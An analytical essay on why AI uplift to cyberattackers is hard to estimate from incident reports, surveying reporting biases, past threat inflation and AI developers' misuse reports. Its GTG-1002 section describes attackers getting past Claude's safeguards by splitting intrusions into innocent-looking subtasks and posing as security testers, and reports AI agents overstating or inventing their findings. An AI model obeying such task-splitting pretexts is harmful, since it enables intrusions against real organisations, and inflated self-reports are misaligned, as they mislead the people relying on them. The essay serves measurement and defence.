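# Estimating how much AI helps attackers from unreliable incident reports

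## What a report of an AI-enabled attack can show

Attackers use AI systems to write fraudulent messages, imitate voices and faces, search software for weaknesses, write malicious code and, in some recent cases, run large parts of a break-in. Public information is a poor guide to either how often they do this or how much it changes what they achieve. Nobody keeps a complete record of cyberattacks. The available reports come from AI companies, security companies, police forces, journalists and criminals, each of whom sees only some attacks and most of whom have something to gain from telling the story in a particular way. Estimating AI's role from these reports resembles epidemiology, where researchers also use recorded cases to draw conclusions about a population they cannot observe directly.

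Published estimates vary widely. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) covers 1,008,597 complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, of which 22,364, or 2.2%, are labelled "AI related". For ransomware (malicious software that locks a victim's systems until someone pays), 16 of 3,611 complaints have that label, about 0.4%. IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) puts the share of malicious breaches at 25%. Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven*, put the share of ransomware attacks at 80%, but MIT Sloan withdrew the paper after the criticism described in TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, spent over 500,000 hours investigating intrusions in 2025. Kutscher (2026) wrote in *M-Trends 2026* that Mandiant does not consider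 2025 the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI.

Most of these can be true together because they measure different things. The FBI labels a complaint as AI-related if it refers to artificial intelligence, so the victim has to notice or suspect AI and then mention it. Complaints with a reported AI link account for $632 million of the more than $8 billion lost to investment scams, and the FBI takes the gap as a sign that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. IBM's figure relies on what breached organisations reported in a survey of 602 of them, which the Ponemon Institute carried out and IBM sponsored. IBM's descriptions of the global result also differ slightly. *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated* (2026) says that more than one in four organisations reported "AI-generated" attacks, while the main announcement says that one in four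 breaches were "AI-enabled".

The two figures also have different denominators, meaning the total number of attacks, attempts or users by which a count of incidents is divided. The FBI divides by a million complaints, which include reports of undelivered parcels and harassment. IBM divides by breaches serious enough for a company to investigate them and estimate their cost. We have no reason to expect the same percentage from both, even if every witness reported accurately.

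### Three claims, and what uplift means

"AI-enabled attack" can stand for any of three claims, and writers often run them together:

1. An attacker uses AI. Leaked chats from the ransomware group Black Basta, for example, show members discussing ChatGPT as a way to draft phishing messages (emails that trick people into giving up access). That makes the group an AI-using attacker.
2. An attack used AI. One of those drafts went to a particular company, and somebody there clicked. This is an AI-assisted attack.
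3. AI changed the result. Without the chatbot the group would have failed at that company, or taken longer, or stolen less.

Evidence that a group uses AI is only weak evidence that it used AI in a particular attack. A group that drafts emails with a chatbot may break into its next victim with a password it bought. Even when a report shows that AI was used in an attack, that is weak evidence that AI made the attack more likely to succeed. A group that sent an AI-written email might have got in just as easily with one of its old templates.

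These claims are easy to confuse. In a widely repeated figure, the security company CrowdStrike reported that attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" rose 89% from 2024 to 2025. As worded, the figure counts attacks by a type of attacker and doesn't show how many of those attacks involved AI. The total could rise simply because CrowdStrike learned that more of the groups it tracks use AI. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds that most of the attacks relied on existing methods. Global News' *Cyberattacks are hitting faster with AI fuelling an 89% jump, data shows* presents the increase as an effect of AI, which is the third claim, but the figure is evidence only for the first.

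The third claim is about uplift, the difference between what an attacker achieves with AI and what the same attacker would have achieved without it. The case without AI never happened, so it can't be observed. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) provides a useful template for stating such effects, in which the writer names the AI system, the human outcome, the population and the alternative being compared. The statement "AI helps hackers" leaves almost all of these unspecified.

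Uplift can be expressed as a difference or a ratio. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) defines "efficacy uplift" as the expected probability that an attack succeeds with AI, divided by the probability without it. If AI raises an attacker's chance of success from 10% to 15%, the ratio is 1.5 and the difference is five percentage points. Going from 1% to 1.5% gives the same ratio but a tenth of the extra successes, so the ratio alone gives little idea of the damage. Uplift can also be measured in outcomes other than success. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, breaks uplift into speed, scale and depth. An attacker could work much faster with AI and still steal the same data.

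A case from the security company Sophos gives an idea of what investigators can and cannot establish here. In May 2026, as Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) describes, its analysts found an attacker running about a dozen AI agents inside a customer's network. The agents wrote malicious software and tested it against security products, and the operator went on to deploy ransomware and steal data. That is strong evidence that the attacker used AI, and good evidence that AI contributed to real intrusions. Sophos also judged that the agents had compressed weeks of work into days. The days are an observation. The weeks are an expert's estimate of how long a human developer would have needed, and no record could have supplied them. (The agents' own notes recorded near-universal success at getting past the security products, which the analysts thought the evidence did not fully support.)

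According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), evidence that attackers have adopted AI comes mainly from incident reports and threat intelligence, which rarely allow confident attribution because any trend in them could be due to AI or to something unrelated. Uplift in this sense, summed over all attacks, would give the attributable fraction, which is the share of attacks that would not have happened, or not have succeeded, without AI.

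### From an attack to a statistic

An attack must be recorded before anyone can argue about how much AI helped the attacker, and it can be missed at several stages.

Someone has to detect an attack before it can be reported. In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, the victim organisation found the first evidence itself 52% of the time and otherwise learned of the intrusion from outside. The median intruder had been inside for 14 days before detection. These figures cover only intrusions that someone eventually found, so they don't measure how many went undetected.

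Next, someone has to recognise that the attacker used AI, and most cases are probably missed at this step. A phishing email looks the same whether a person or a model wrote it, and malicious code carries no reliable mark of its author. Sophos could identify the AI agents in the May 2026 case because the attacker had left the whole development framework on a device that analysts could examine. Had the attacker done that work on a machine elsewhere, analysts would very likely have recorded the same intrusion as ordinary ransomware. Sophos concludes that AI help leaves no visible trace in the technical data from many incidents, and that AI use is likely more common than any security company can directly show. Evidence also disappears over time. Kutscher describes intrusions that lasted nearly 400 days at organisations that keep logs for 90 days, which leaves investigators with no trace of how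 the attacker got in or whether AI helped them do so.

Someone also has to publish the incident, and many victims prefer to stay silent because they fear lawsuits, leaks or disruption. The best figure is old but unusually reliable, because the FBI had secretly penetrated the systems of the ransomware gang Hive and could see who the victims were. Axios' *FBI wants more ransomware victims to report attacks* (2023) reports that Christopher Wray, the FBI's director at the time, estimated that only 20% of Hive's victims had reported to law enforcement. Former officials told Axios they had expected a much lower figure.

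Finally, others repeat and count what someone published. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a monitor that collects AI incidents from the news. The incident in one entry, *AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Surge as Adversaries Exploit and Target AI Systems* (2026), is a CrowdStrike report that summarises many intrusions. The monitor counts this summary as one more incident, although some of the intrusions may already have their own entries.

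Four kinds of source feed this chain, and each sees a different part of it. AI developers see the AI use itself, but only on their own services, as in the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Security companies see the victims' networks, which hold many traces of the attack but few of AI. Criminals know whether they used AI and reveal it in forum posts, advertisements and leaked chats, though they may be boasting to customers. The press and the incident databases mostly pass on what the others found, and their choices determine which cases the public hears about and how often.

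### The chain as a formula

The steps up to publication fit in one line:

expected published incidents = N × π × d × r × q + F

- N is the number of attacks in some period.
- π is the share of them that used AI.
- d is the chance that someone detects an AI-assisted attack.
- r is the chance that, having detected it, someone recognises the AI use.
- q is the chance that a recognised case gets published.
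- F is the number of published cases that are false: no AI, or no attack.

Suppose there are 10,000 attacks and 20% of them use AI, which makes 2,000 AI-assisted attacks. If defenders detect half of these, 1,000 remain. If investigators recognise the AI in 5% of those, 50 remain. If a fifth of the recognised cases reach the public, there are 10 published incidents, assuming F is zero. These numbers are invented, but none is outlandish.

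Suppose that investigators get better at spotting AI and publishers become more interested in it, so that r doubles to 0.1 and q doubles to 0.4. The expected count rises from 10 to 40. A chart of these counts would appear to show AI-assisted attacks quadrupling, even though attackers had changed nothing. Something like this could be happening. Andy Piazza, a threat-intelligence director at the security company Palo Alto Networks, argues in Unit 42's *AI, Automation and Attacks* that market demand for "AI impact" helps make these campaigns look louder in the media than they are in practice.

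Without outside information, one also cannot use the formula to infer the number of AI-assisted attacks from the published count. If only 2% of attacks used AI, but investigators recognised it half the time, the expected count would again be 10, even though there would be 200 AI-assisted attacks instead of 2,000.

In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) raise the same problem for AI incidents in general. They point out that a raw count mixes the propensity to report, the scale of AI use and the frequency of harm per use. They prefer trends to absolute numbers because a constant bias cancels out when one year's count is divided by another's. This works if the bias is constant, but for cyberattacks r and q are likely to be changing, and some data series are too new to show a trend. The FBI's table of complainants over 60, for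 example, has no "AI related" entry for 2023 or 2024 because the bureau did not yet capture that label.

### Selection, and errors in both directions

The chain reduces the number of attacks in the count and also changes which kinds of attack it includes. Selection is the process by which some incidents enter a dataset and others do not, so that the dataset differs from the full set of incidents.

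Suppose that in 1,900 of the 2,000 AI-assisted attacks in the earlier example, the attacker only used AI to polish some text, while in the other 100, AI agents did much of the work. Defenders detect half of each kind. If investigators recognise AI in 1% of the detected text-polishing cases and 80% of the detected agent-run cases, they recognise about 10 of the first and 40 of the second. The overall recognition rate is still about 5%, but agent-run attacks make up four in five of the recognised cases, compared with one in twenty of all the AI-assisted attacks. Editors and companies then add to this bias by picking the more exciting cases to publish. Anthropic states that the cases in its September 2026 report are the most notable and novel it has found, not typical misuse, and Mengesha and colleagues note that databases built from news over-represent acute, dramatic events reported in English.

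Some datasets include only cases that involve AI. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) sorts a year of Anthropic's investigations into attackers' use of AI according to the techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attack methods. Because every case involves AI, the results can show what attackers who use AI do with it, but the percentages are not shares of all attacks.

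False claims, by contrast, inflate the count. In August 2025 the security company ESET announced that it had discovered PromptLock, an AI-powered ransomware program, which later turned out to be most likely an academic proof of concept that no criminal had used. The FBI's label can also be wrong. Sophos investigated a fraud built around a fake "AI-powered" investment platform, in which the victim's group chats appear to have been the work of an organised team of people following scripts. A complaint about such a scheme would mention AI whether or not the fraudsters had used any. Mengesha and colleagues treat recorded harm as a hard lower bound on true harm, but because of such errors this holds only while F is close to zero.

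F can matter even when investigators rarely mistake an ordinary attack for an AI-assisted one. In the worked example, 8,000 attacks did not use AI, and defenders detect 4,000 of them. If investigators wrongly see AI in 1% of those, they make 40 mistakes. If a fifth of these become public, 8 false incidents join the 10 true ones. Someone who audited this public list of 18 incidents and found nearly half of them wrong could dismiss the whole subject as hype, even though the example includes 2,000 AI-assisted attacks, more than 100 for every incident on the list.

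## How cyber threats were exaggerated before generative AI

Long before chatbots, people suspected that warnings about cyberattacks were mostly hype, and they were often right. The best-known statement of this view is *Loving the Cyber Bomb?* (2011), by Jerry Brito and Tate Watkins of the Mercatus Center at George Mason University. They accused officials, contractors and journalists of threat inflation, which means presenting a danger as larger or more certain than the evidence supports. Brito and Watkins reviewed the influential warnings of the time, including a 2008 CSIS commission report and Richard Clarke and Robert Knake's book *Cyber War*, and found predictions of catastrophe with very little evidence that a reader could check. They compared this with the run-up to the Iraq war, when officials also appealed to intelligence that the public couldn't see.

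The usual reply was that the best evidence is secret. Intelligence agencies do see attacks that nobody else sees, and by 2010 the Stuxnet program had damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran, which showed that code could wreck machinery. But outsiders cannot tell secret evidence from missing evidence, and Brito and Watkins were asking only that the government declassify some of the secret evidence. It is harder to answer the reply that a motive to exaggerate doesn't make a claim false. A company that sells antivirus software would profit from a true warning as well as from a false one. The more useful cases are therefore those in which somebody later checked the claim.

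### Losses extrapolated from a few answers

In January 2009 the antivirus company McAfee announced that companies worldwide had lost more than $1 trillion in the previous year through data theft and cybercrime. President Obama used the figure in a speech that May, and Keith Alexander, the director of the National Security Agency, was still citing it in July 2012.

Maass and Rajagopalan (2012), writing for the news organisation ProPublica, traced the origin of McAfee's $1 trillion figure. A marketing firm hired by McAfee had surveyed about 1,000 executives, whose companies reported losing an average of $4.6 million in intellectual property each. Researchers at Purdue University analysed the answers and helped to write a report, which did not include the $1 trillion figure. McAfee's technology, marketing and sales staff then multiplied the average loss by the number of "similar companies" in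 the countries surveyed, and McAfee put the result in its press release. To reach $1 trillion, about 217,000 companies would have to lose as much on average as those surveyed. One of the Purdue researchers saw a draft of the release a few days before it was published and raised concerns about the figure. Melissa Hathaway, who led the White House review that cited the figure, told the reporters that it had seemed sound because it appeared to come from Purdue.

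Alexander also said that the theft of intellectual property cost American companies $250 billion a year, and credited the security company Symantec. Symantec had taken the number from elsewhere, and its footnote cited a legal paper that does not mention it. The correct footnote would have led to a 2003 speech by the director of the FBI. The FBI said it had not developed the number and pointed to a Justice Department document, which credited the US Trade Representative. That office pointed to a paper from the Chamber of Commerce, which credited the FBI.

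In 2013 McAfee sponsored a more careful estimate. In its announcement, CSIS (2013) put the annual loss to the US economy at $100 billion and described earlier estimates as "years of guesswork".

Why do such surveys go wrong so badly? Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*, gave the clearest explanation. To turn a survey into a national total, the analyst multiplies each reported loss by the size of the population and divides by the number of respondents:

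amount one respondent adds = (population ÷ respondents) × reported loss

Scaling a survey of 1,000 people up to a population of 200 million multiplies each reported loss by 200,000. One person who reports losing $50,000 therefore adds $10 billion to the national estimate, though nobody has checked whether they lost the money.

This matters more because a few victims account for most of the money lost. Florêncio and Herley model losses with a Pareto distribution, in which the top fraction P of people hold a share P^((α−2)/(α−1)) of the total. The lower α is (it must stay above 2), the more concentrated the losses. At α = 2.32, which fits the distribution of wealth in the United States, the top 1% hold about a third of the total. At the concentration they found in one set of FBI complaints, the top 1% account for nearly four-fifths. If 2% of people are victims of some crime and their losses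 are only as concentrated as US wealth, a survey of 1,000 people will find about 20 victims, and the worst-hit one will account for about half of the estimate.

The Federal Trade Commission's surveys of identity theft show how much a few answers can change an estimate. The estimated annual cost was $47 billion in 2004, $15.6 billion in 2006 and $54 billion in 2008. The 2006 survey reached nearly 5,000 people, and the analysts discarded two answers that would have added $37.3 billion, more than twice the total from all the other answers. Including them would have raised the 2006 estimate to about $53 billion and eliminated the apparent drop. The analysts were probably right to discard them, since they judged that one did not describe identity theft at all.

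False answers also mostly inflate estimates of losses. A victim who lost $500 can understate the loss by at most $500 but can overstate it by any amount. When a crime is rare, even a small share of false reports can distort its estimated rate. If 1% of people are victims and another 1% falsely claim to be, up to half of the reported cases could be invented. The estimated rate of a rare crime will also be about five times too high if victims are five times as likely as everyone else to answer the survey.

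Florêncio and Herley concluded that no faith can be placed in these surveys. That seems right for the dollar totals, though the surveys can also underestimate losses. When a few enormous losses make up nearly all of the total, most samples miss them and give an estimate that is too low.

Surveys about AI have some of the same faults. IBM's 25% figure is a share of breaches rather than a sum of money, so no single answer can change it much. Mistaken answers can still distort it, because a company that wrongly blames AI counts as much as one that has proof. Extreme values become a problem again when someone multiplies a share like this by an estimate of the global cost of cybercrime.

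### A more careful account of the cost

In February 2011 the defence contractor Detica estimated, in a report for the Cabinet Office, that cybercrime cost the UK £27 billion a year, about 1.8% of GDP. Detica attributed £21 billion of this to espionage against companies and the theft of their business secrets. Few experts believed the estimate, and the chief scientist at the Ministry of Defence asked a group of academics what was known about the cost of cybercrime.

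*Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (Anderson, Barton and colleagues, 2012) separated what criminals earn, what victims lose directly, what society loses indirectly (through people giving up on online banking, for example) and what everyone spends on defence. These amounts can differ enormously, so people can make the same crime look alarming or minor by choosing which one to quote. For example, the network of hijacked computers behind a third of the spam sent in 2010 earned its owners about $2.7 million, while the world probably spent more than $1 billion on keeping spam out.

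They also separated old crimes that had moved online from new ones. Tax and welfare fraud cost each citizen hundreds of pounds, euros or dollars a year, and payment fraud cost far less. Common scams that depended on the internet, such as fake antivirus software, brought in tens of pence or cents per citizen. They refused to total the figures in their table because they expected people to quote the total without the caveats.

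*Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019), in which most of the same group repeated the exercise, found much the same overall picture. Payment fraud had more than doubled in value but had fallen slightly as a share of all payments, because the payment system had grown even faster. Any rising count, including one of criminals who use AI, needs to be compared with overall growth in this way. If people of every kind use chatbots more each year, the number of criminals who use them will rise too, even if crime does not.

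Better methods have narrowed the range of estimates, but it is still wide. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) reviewed 27 estimates and built a new one from a British survey of businesses, an American survey of individuals and figures for security spending. The result was about $500 billion a year worldwide, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The paper acknowledges how much this depends on judgement. The American survey covered six kinds of crime, which made up about 30% of cybercrime against individuals by the survey's own calculation, but only 14% by 2024 according to another. Dividing by 30% gives a global loss to individuals of roughly $200 billion, and dividing by 14% gives more than $400 billion. The paper's total uses the lower figure, so it may be too low. The business figure may also be too low, since the British survey took cost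 data from fewer than 80 large companies and might have missed the very largest.

A 20% rise in cybercrime caused by AI would add about $100 billion a year in costs. That is a great deal of harm, but it would be too small to detect when the interval for total costs is $900 billion wide. Lukosiute and colleagues conclude that total costs cannot reveal the effect of AI, even after the fact.

### Logins and addresses from Russia

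In November 2011 a pump failed at the Curran-Gardner water district in Illinois. Analysts at a state "fusion center", an office where police and federal agencies pool intelligence, learned that someone had logged on to the district's system from Russia five months earlier. They concluded that hackers had stolen a contractor's password and broken the pump. Their memo leaked, and dozens of sensational stories followed, some calling the incident the first time a hacker had destroyed American infrastructure (Zetter, 2011, *Comedy of Errors Led to False 'Water-Pump Hack' Report*).

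The login was real and belonged to the contractor, Jim Mimlitz, who had been on holiday in Russia. Mimlitz told the Associated Press (2011) that one phone call would have cleared the matter up. A federal team from ICS-CERT, which handles incidents in industrial control systems, inspected the site and its logs with the FBI and found no evidence of an intrusion or stolen passwords.

The story depended on the login being hostile and causing the failure, and the analysts had evidence for neither. But they had plenty of detail, which made the story persuasive. SiliconANGLE (2011) reported that Joe Weiss, the control-systems expert who had publicised the memo, wrote on his blog that he remained unconvinced by the federal denial, partly because the memo had been so specific. There was a Russian address, but it had an innocent explanation.

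The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) publicly blamed the fusion center. A year later, a Senate investigation revealed that the department had issued a false report of its own (Zetter, 2012, *DHS Issued False 'Water Pump Hack' Report; Called It a 'Success'*). According to Techdirt's *DHS* (2012), officials told the investigators that the report had served its purpose, which was to "generate interest". If an agency judges a warning by the interest it attracts, it has little reason to make that phone call.

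Five years later a similar mistake reached the front pages. On 30 December 2016 the *Washington Post* reported that Russian hackers had penetrated the US electricity grid through a utility in Vermont. DHS and the FBI had just published a list of indicators of compromise for Russian hacking, meaning technical traces, such as internet addresses, that let others check for the same attack. Burlington Electric searched for them and found a match on one laptop, which was not connected to the grid. The *Post* withdrew the claim about the grid, and within days it reported that the alert had gone off when an employee checked a Yahoo email account. The listed address carried a lot of ordinary traffic. (MuckRock's *The other Russian cyberattack that never happened* compares the two cases, although its writer moves the Illinois pump to Indiana.)

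An indicator is useful only if it rarely appears when the thing it indicates is absent. Signs of AI often fail this test because people also write fluent phishing emails and tidy comments in malicious code. An analyst who treats either as proof of AI repeats the Vermont mistake.

### Sensor readings counted as attacks

Automatic measurements don't rely on respondents telling the truth, but someone still has to decide what to count. When Dutch police took down the Bredolab botnet, a network of hijacked computers, it was said to have infected 30 million machines. Anderson and colleagues put the real number at about 3 million. Many such estimates counted internet addresses, which can inflate the total because a provider may assign one infected computer many addresses over time.

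The security company Norse made a more political error. Norse ran a large network of sensors, machines that imitate real systems and record whoever contacts them, and was known for a website that showed "attacks" moving across a world map. In April 2015, while the United States was negotiating with Iran over its nuclear programme, Norse and the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, published *The Growing Cyberthreat from Iran*. According to the report, attacks on the sensors from Iranian addresses had more than doubled in just over a year.

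Robert M. Lee, a specialist in industrial security and former US Air Force officer, objected that much of what Norse called attacks was scanning. A scan is a brief contact that checks whether a machine is there and what it runs. Criminals, researchers, search engines and students all run scans. Since 2013, anyone with a fast connection and free software has been able to scan nearly every address on the older part of the internet in under an hour. A company with a million sensors could therefore log a million "attacks" from a single curious person. An Iranian address also doesn't establish that the Iranian government, or even an Iranian, was behind the contact. Norse collapsed early in 2016, after the journalist Brian Krebs published an investigation of it.

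The sensors probably worked as intended. The error was calling what they recorded "attacks", which made a change in background noise look like a change in Iranian policy. CrowdStrike's 89% rise in attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" depends on a label in much the same way.

### Hypothetical attacks reported as real

In January 2024 the Swiss newspaper *Aargauer Zeitung* described an attack in which criminals hijacked three million internet-connected toothbrushes and used them to knock a Swiss company's website offline for four hours. The source was an employee of the security company Fortinet. English-language news sites picked up the story in February, and security researchers soon asked which company had been attacked and which model of toothbrush had been used. Most "smart" toothbrushes connect to a phone over Bluetooth and have no internet connection of their own.

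Fortinet then said that it had mentioned the toothbrushes in an interview as an illustration, and suggested that translation had made it unclear whether the attack was hypothetical or real. The newspaper replied that Fortinet's staff had presented the attack as real and had seen the text before publication. These accounts conflict, but under either one, nobody who repeated the story had found a victim.

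Economists' models can go through the same change. In 2018 the RAND Corporation, a research institute, published three models of the global cost of cyber risk, with totals of $799 billion, $10.1 trillion and $22.5 trillion. Lukosiute and colleagues point out that the first two don't include the probability of an attack. Those two estimate what would be lost if attacks succeeded against everything exposed, and the second treats all assets as exposed, including cornfields. The third takes about 900 incidents serious enough to enter a commercial database and assumes that other businesses lose the same fraction of their revenue. RAND was not trying to measure actual losses. Quoting the largest total as the yearly cost of cybercrime implies that criminals destroy about 22% of the world's output each year.

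Claims about AI are especially prone to this fault because demonstrations are easy to produce. PromptLock, the AI-powered ransomware that turned out to be most likely an academic proof of concept, is the closest parallel to the toothbrushes, although the program did exist. A demonstration is good evidence that an attack is possible, but not that anyone has been a victim.

### Were data breaches growing?

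All these errors concern the size of a threat at one moment. Claims about trends need a different check, and *Hype and Heavy Tails*, a 2015 paper by Benjamin Edwards, Steven Hofmeyr and Stephanie Forrest, provides a good one. It tested the common belief that data breaches were getting bigger and more frequent, using more than 2,000 American breaches from the previous ten years recorded by the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a consumer group.

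Their model treats the size and frequency of breaches separately. The number of records exposed in a breach follows a log-normal distribution, so its logarithm follows a bell curve. The number of breaches per day follows a negative binomial distribution, which suits events that cluster more than they would by chance. They then tested whether letting the typical size and frequency change over time improved the fit, and found no growth in either over the decade.

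The "heavy tails" of the title explain how so many people could have seen a trend. In a log-normal distribution, the mean is e^(σ²/2) times the median, where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithms. If σ is 3, for example, the mean is about 90 times the median. The total for a year then depends mainly on its one or two largest breaches, and it can jump tenfold by chance.

Breaches also keep setting new size records when the underlying risk is constant. If each year's largest breach is drawn independently from the same distribution, the tenth year has a one in ten chance of containing the largest so far. Adding up the chances for years two to ten gives about two expected new records in that time. If the distribution has heavy tails, some of them will beat the old record by a huge margin. A newspaper could therefore truthfully announce the largest breach in history every few years without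 any increase in risk.

The finding covers only breaches that became public, so attacks that nobody detected or disclosed could have risen while the trend in the data stayed flat. The number of records exposed is also a poor measure of harm. Spencer Wheatley, Thomas Maillart and Didier Sornette reached a less comforting result in 2016. They studied only the larger breaches, included other countries, and found that the extreme end of the distribution was getting heavier. Still, few claims about AI meet the standard set by the study by Edwards and colleagues. A series of increasingly spectacular AI-assisted attacks could occur because AI is making attacks worse, but it could also occur without any change in the risk, and only a model of the ordinary variation can distinguish the two.

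### Ransomware, the threat that careful people underrated

Sceptics can also underestimate a threat. The 2012 study by Anderson and colleagues did not cover ransomware. By 2019 ransomware had become worth including, and the new version of the study put the losses at "well over $10 million". Woods (2023) looked back at this estimate in *Research Redux*, published on the website of the cyber insurer Coalition. One of the estimate's two sources was a study of a single ransomware program over five months in 2013 and 2014, and the other had found $16 million in payments to criminals between 2015 and 2017. The newest data were therefore about two years old on publication, when ransomware was about to become an epidemic. Insurance claims soon ran into billions of dollars.

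The authors knew that the figure was too low. Richard Clayton, one of them, told an audience in July 2019 that actual losses would be several orders of magnitude higher than the criminals' revenue, as the slides of Clayton (2019), in *Plus Ça Change*, record. But the number in print was small, and someone who had learned to distrust security companies and relied on the best academic work could easily have filed ransomware under minor crimes. (The same slides predict that in the short term "deep fakes and AI will sound very scary".)

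This error had a different cause from the others. Nobody gained from a low figure, but the estimate relied on solid published sources, which take years to appear. If a crime grows tenfold in that time, careful estimates will still show it as small when it is already large. Low estimates can also come from assuming that cybercrime must behave like familiar crimes. An author at NIST, the US standards agency, objects that some accepted totals assume losses cannot exceed those from car crashes or petty theft. The same author gives a high estimate of $770 billion for all US industries, which also rests on uncertain assumptions.

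Evidence about AI has both problems. Companies that sell defences publish alarming figures within weeks, while slower sources describe models that attackers have since replaced. The FBI's report for 2025 could not have shown even a steep rise in AI-assisted fraud, because it had no earlier AI figures for comparison.

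## Misuse reports published by AI developers

AI developers can see how an attacker works with their model, which police and security companies almost never can. If someone uses Claude to write malicious code, Anthropic can see the request, the answer and the account's history, including when it was active and how fast it sent requests. An investigator who later finds the same code on a victim's computer usually has only the code.

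How much of an attack the developer can see depends on how the attacker uses the model. If the attacker asks a chatbot for a phishing email, the developer can't tell whether they sent it or whether anybody clicked. The developer sees much more when the attacker uses an AI agent, which runs programs and reads the results by itself. Whatever the agent finds inside a victim's network passes through the developer's service, so analysts can sometimes follow an intrusion almost step by step. They can no longer follow it once the attacker sells the data or gives someone else access to the network. Some of their record is the model's own summaries of its progress, which may be wrong.

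A developer cannot see what attackers do with other companies' models or with models they run on their own computers. Its records of its own service can also point to the wrong person. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes a political activist who ran a month-long hacking campaign using only stolen API keys, the credentials that let a customer's software use the model. The traffic therefore appeared to come from the keys' owners. Another group sold cheap access to "Claude" but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model, so those customers would have wrongly called themselves Claude users.

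### From a flag to a published case

A case can begin with a tip from outside or with a classifier, an automated system that looks for signs of misuse. Anthropic first identified one Russian propaganda operation through a tip from the research project All Eyes on Wagner. Once a case is open, Anthropic's Threat Intelligence team reconstructs what the account holder did, bans the account, and may warn victims and the authorities. Someone also has to decide whether to include the case in a public report.

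AI developers start with the AI use and have to work out whether there was an attack, unlike security companies, which start with an attack and look for signs of AI use. Developers will therefore rarely mistake an ordinary attack for an AI-assisted one. Their typical false positive is a security tester, a student or a boastful beginner who never attacked anyone.

Long, busy campaigns are also easier to catch. In the espionage case that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, the hackers avoided notice at first by posing as security testers, but their sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Someone who asks for a single script and leaves gives a classifier much less evidence.

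### The GTG-1002 campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is the best-known misuse report so far. It describes a group that the company calls GTG-1002 and attributes to the Chinese state. Investigators noticed the group in mid-September and spent ten days mapping its activity, banning accounts as they found them.

The hackers had built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and connected it to widely available security-testing tools. After an operator entered a target, the framework split the job into small tasks that each looked legitimate by itself and gave them to several copies of Claude. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security companies and were testing defences. Claude mapped networks, looked for weaknesses, tried stolen passwords and sorted stolen data. Humans approved the step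 from scouting to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords, and the final choice of data to take.

The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. If that means four or five, the group got into roughly one target in seven.

Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, gave some of the evidence for the Chinese connection in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. The group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state groups, and its targets fitted the interests of China's Ministry of State Security. Its members mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seem to have stopped for a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was more evidence that he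 could not disclose, which leaves outsiders in much the same position as Brito and Watkins in 2011, when officials told them that the best evidence was classified. China's Foreign Ministry replied that China does not support hacking, according to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*.

### What the 80 to 90% measures

Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the "tactical" work by itself, and that humans supplied 10 to 20% of the total effort. It based this on the tempo of the operation, the volume of requests and patterns of activity. At its peak the system made thousands of requests, with several operations per second, which nobody could do by hand. Far more data went into the model than text came out, which Anthropic took as a sign that Claude was analysing stolen files and not just explaining things to a human reader.

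This is strong evidence that software was running the operation from moment to moment, but much weaker evidence for any particular percentage, because Anthropic doesn't say what the percentage is a share of. Anthropic gives timings for two examples. In the first, Claude works for one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness, and a human spends two to ten minutes reviewing the result. In the second, Claude spends two to six hours extracting data from a database, and the human spends five to twenty minutes. Measured by time, AI did somewhere between 86% and 99% of the work in both examples.

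Other units give very different answers. If we count requests to the model, the human share is probably close to zero. If we count important decisions, which Anthropic put at perhaps four to six per campaign, humans made all of them. The estimate of tactical work also seems to leave out building the framework, which Klein called the hardest part of the system and the one that needed the most human labour. A reader who hears that AI did 90% of an attack could reasonably infer that the attackers needed a tenth of the usual skill, but none of these measures supports that.

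Klein's other estimate is closer to a measure of uplift. He told CyberScoop that the same work would have taken a team of about ten people. Like Sophos' estimate of weeks compressed into days, this is an expert's judgement. It covers the labour saved but not the effect on the attackers' success, since ten skilled people might have broken into more or fewer of the 30 targets.

Anthropic also admitted that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. Claude reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. This admission makes the rest of the account somewhat more credible, since a company that only wanted to advertise its model's power could have left it out. Some apparent successes in Anthropic's logs were therefore false, which is probably why the company refers to intrusions it "validated".

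### The critics and the replies

The most common complaint was that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. Toby Murray, a computer scientist at the University of Melbourne, pointed out in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (2025) that without these indicators, other organisations could not tell whether the same hackers had attacked them. A commentator whom The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* identifies as Kostas T called the report "90% Flex 10% Value", and Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote that it contained nothing defenders could act on.

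Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology companies, research labs and others that have information-sharing agreements with it. This answers the complaint about defence, at least for organisations with such an agreement, but it does not help anyone else check the story.

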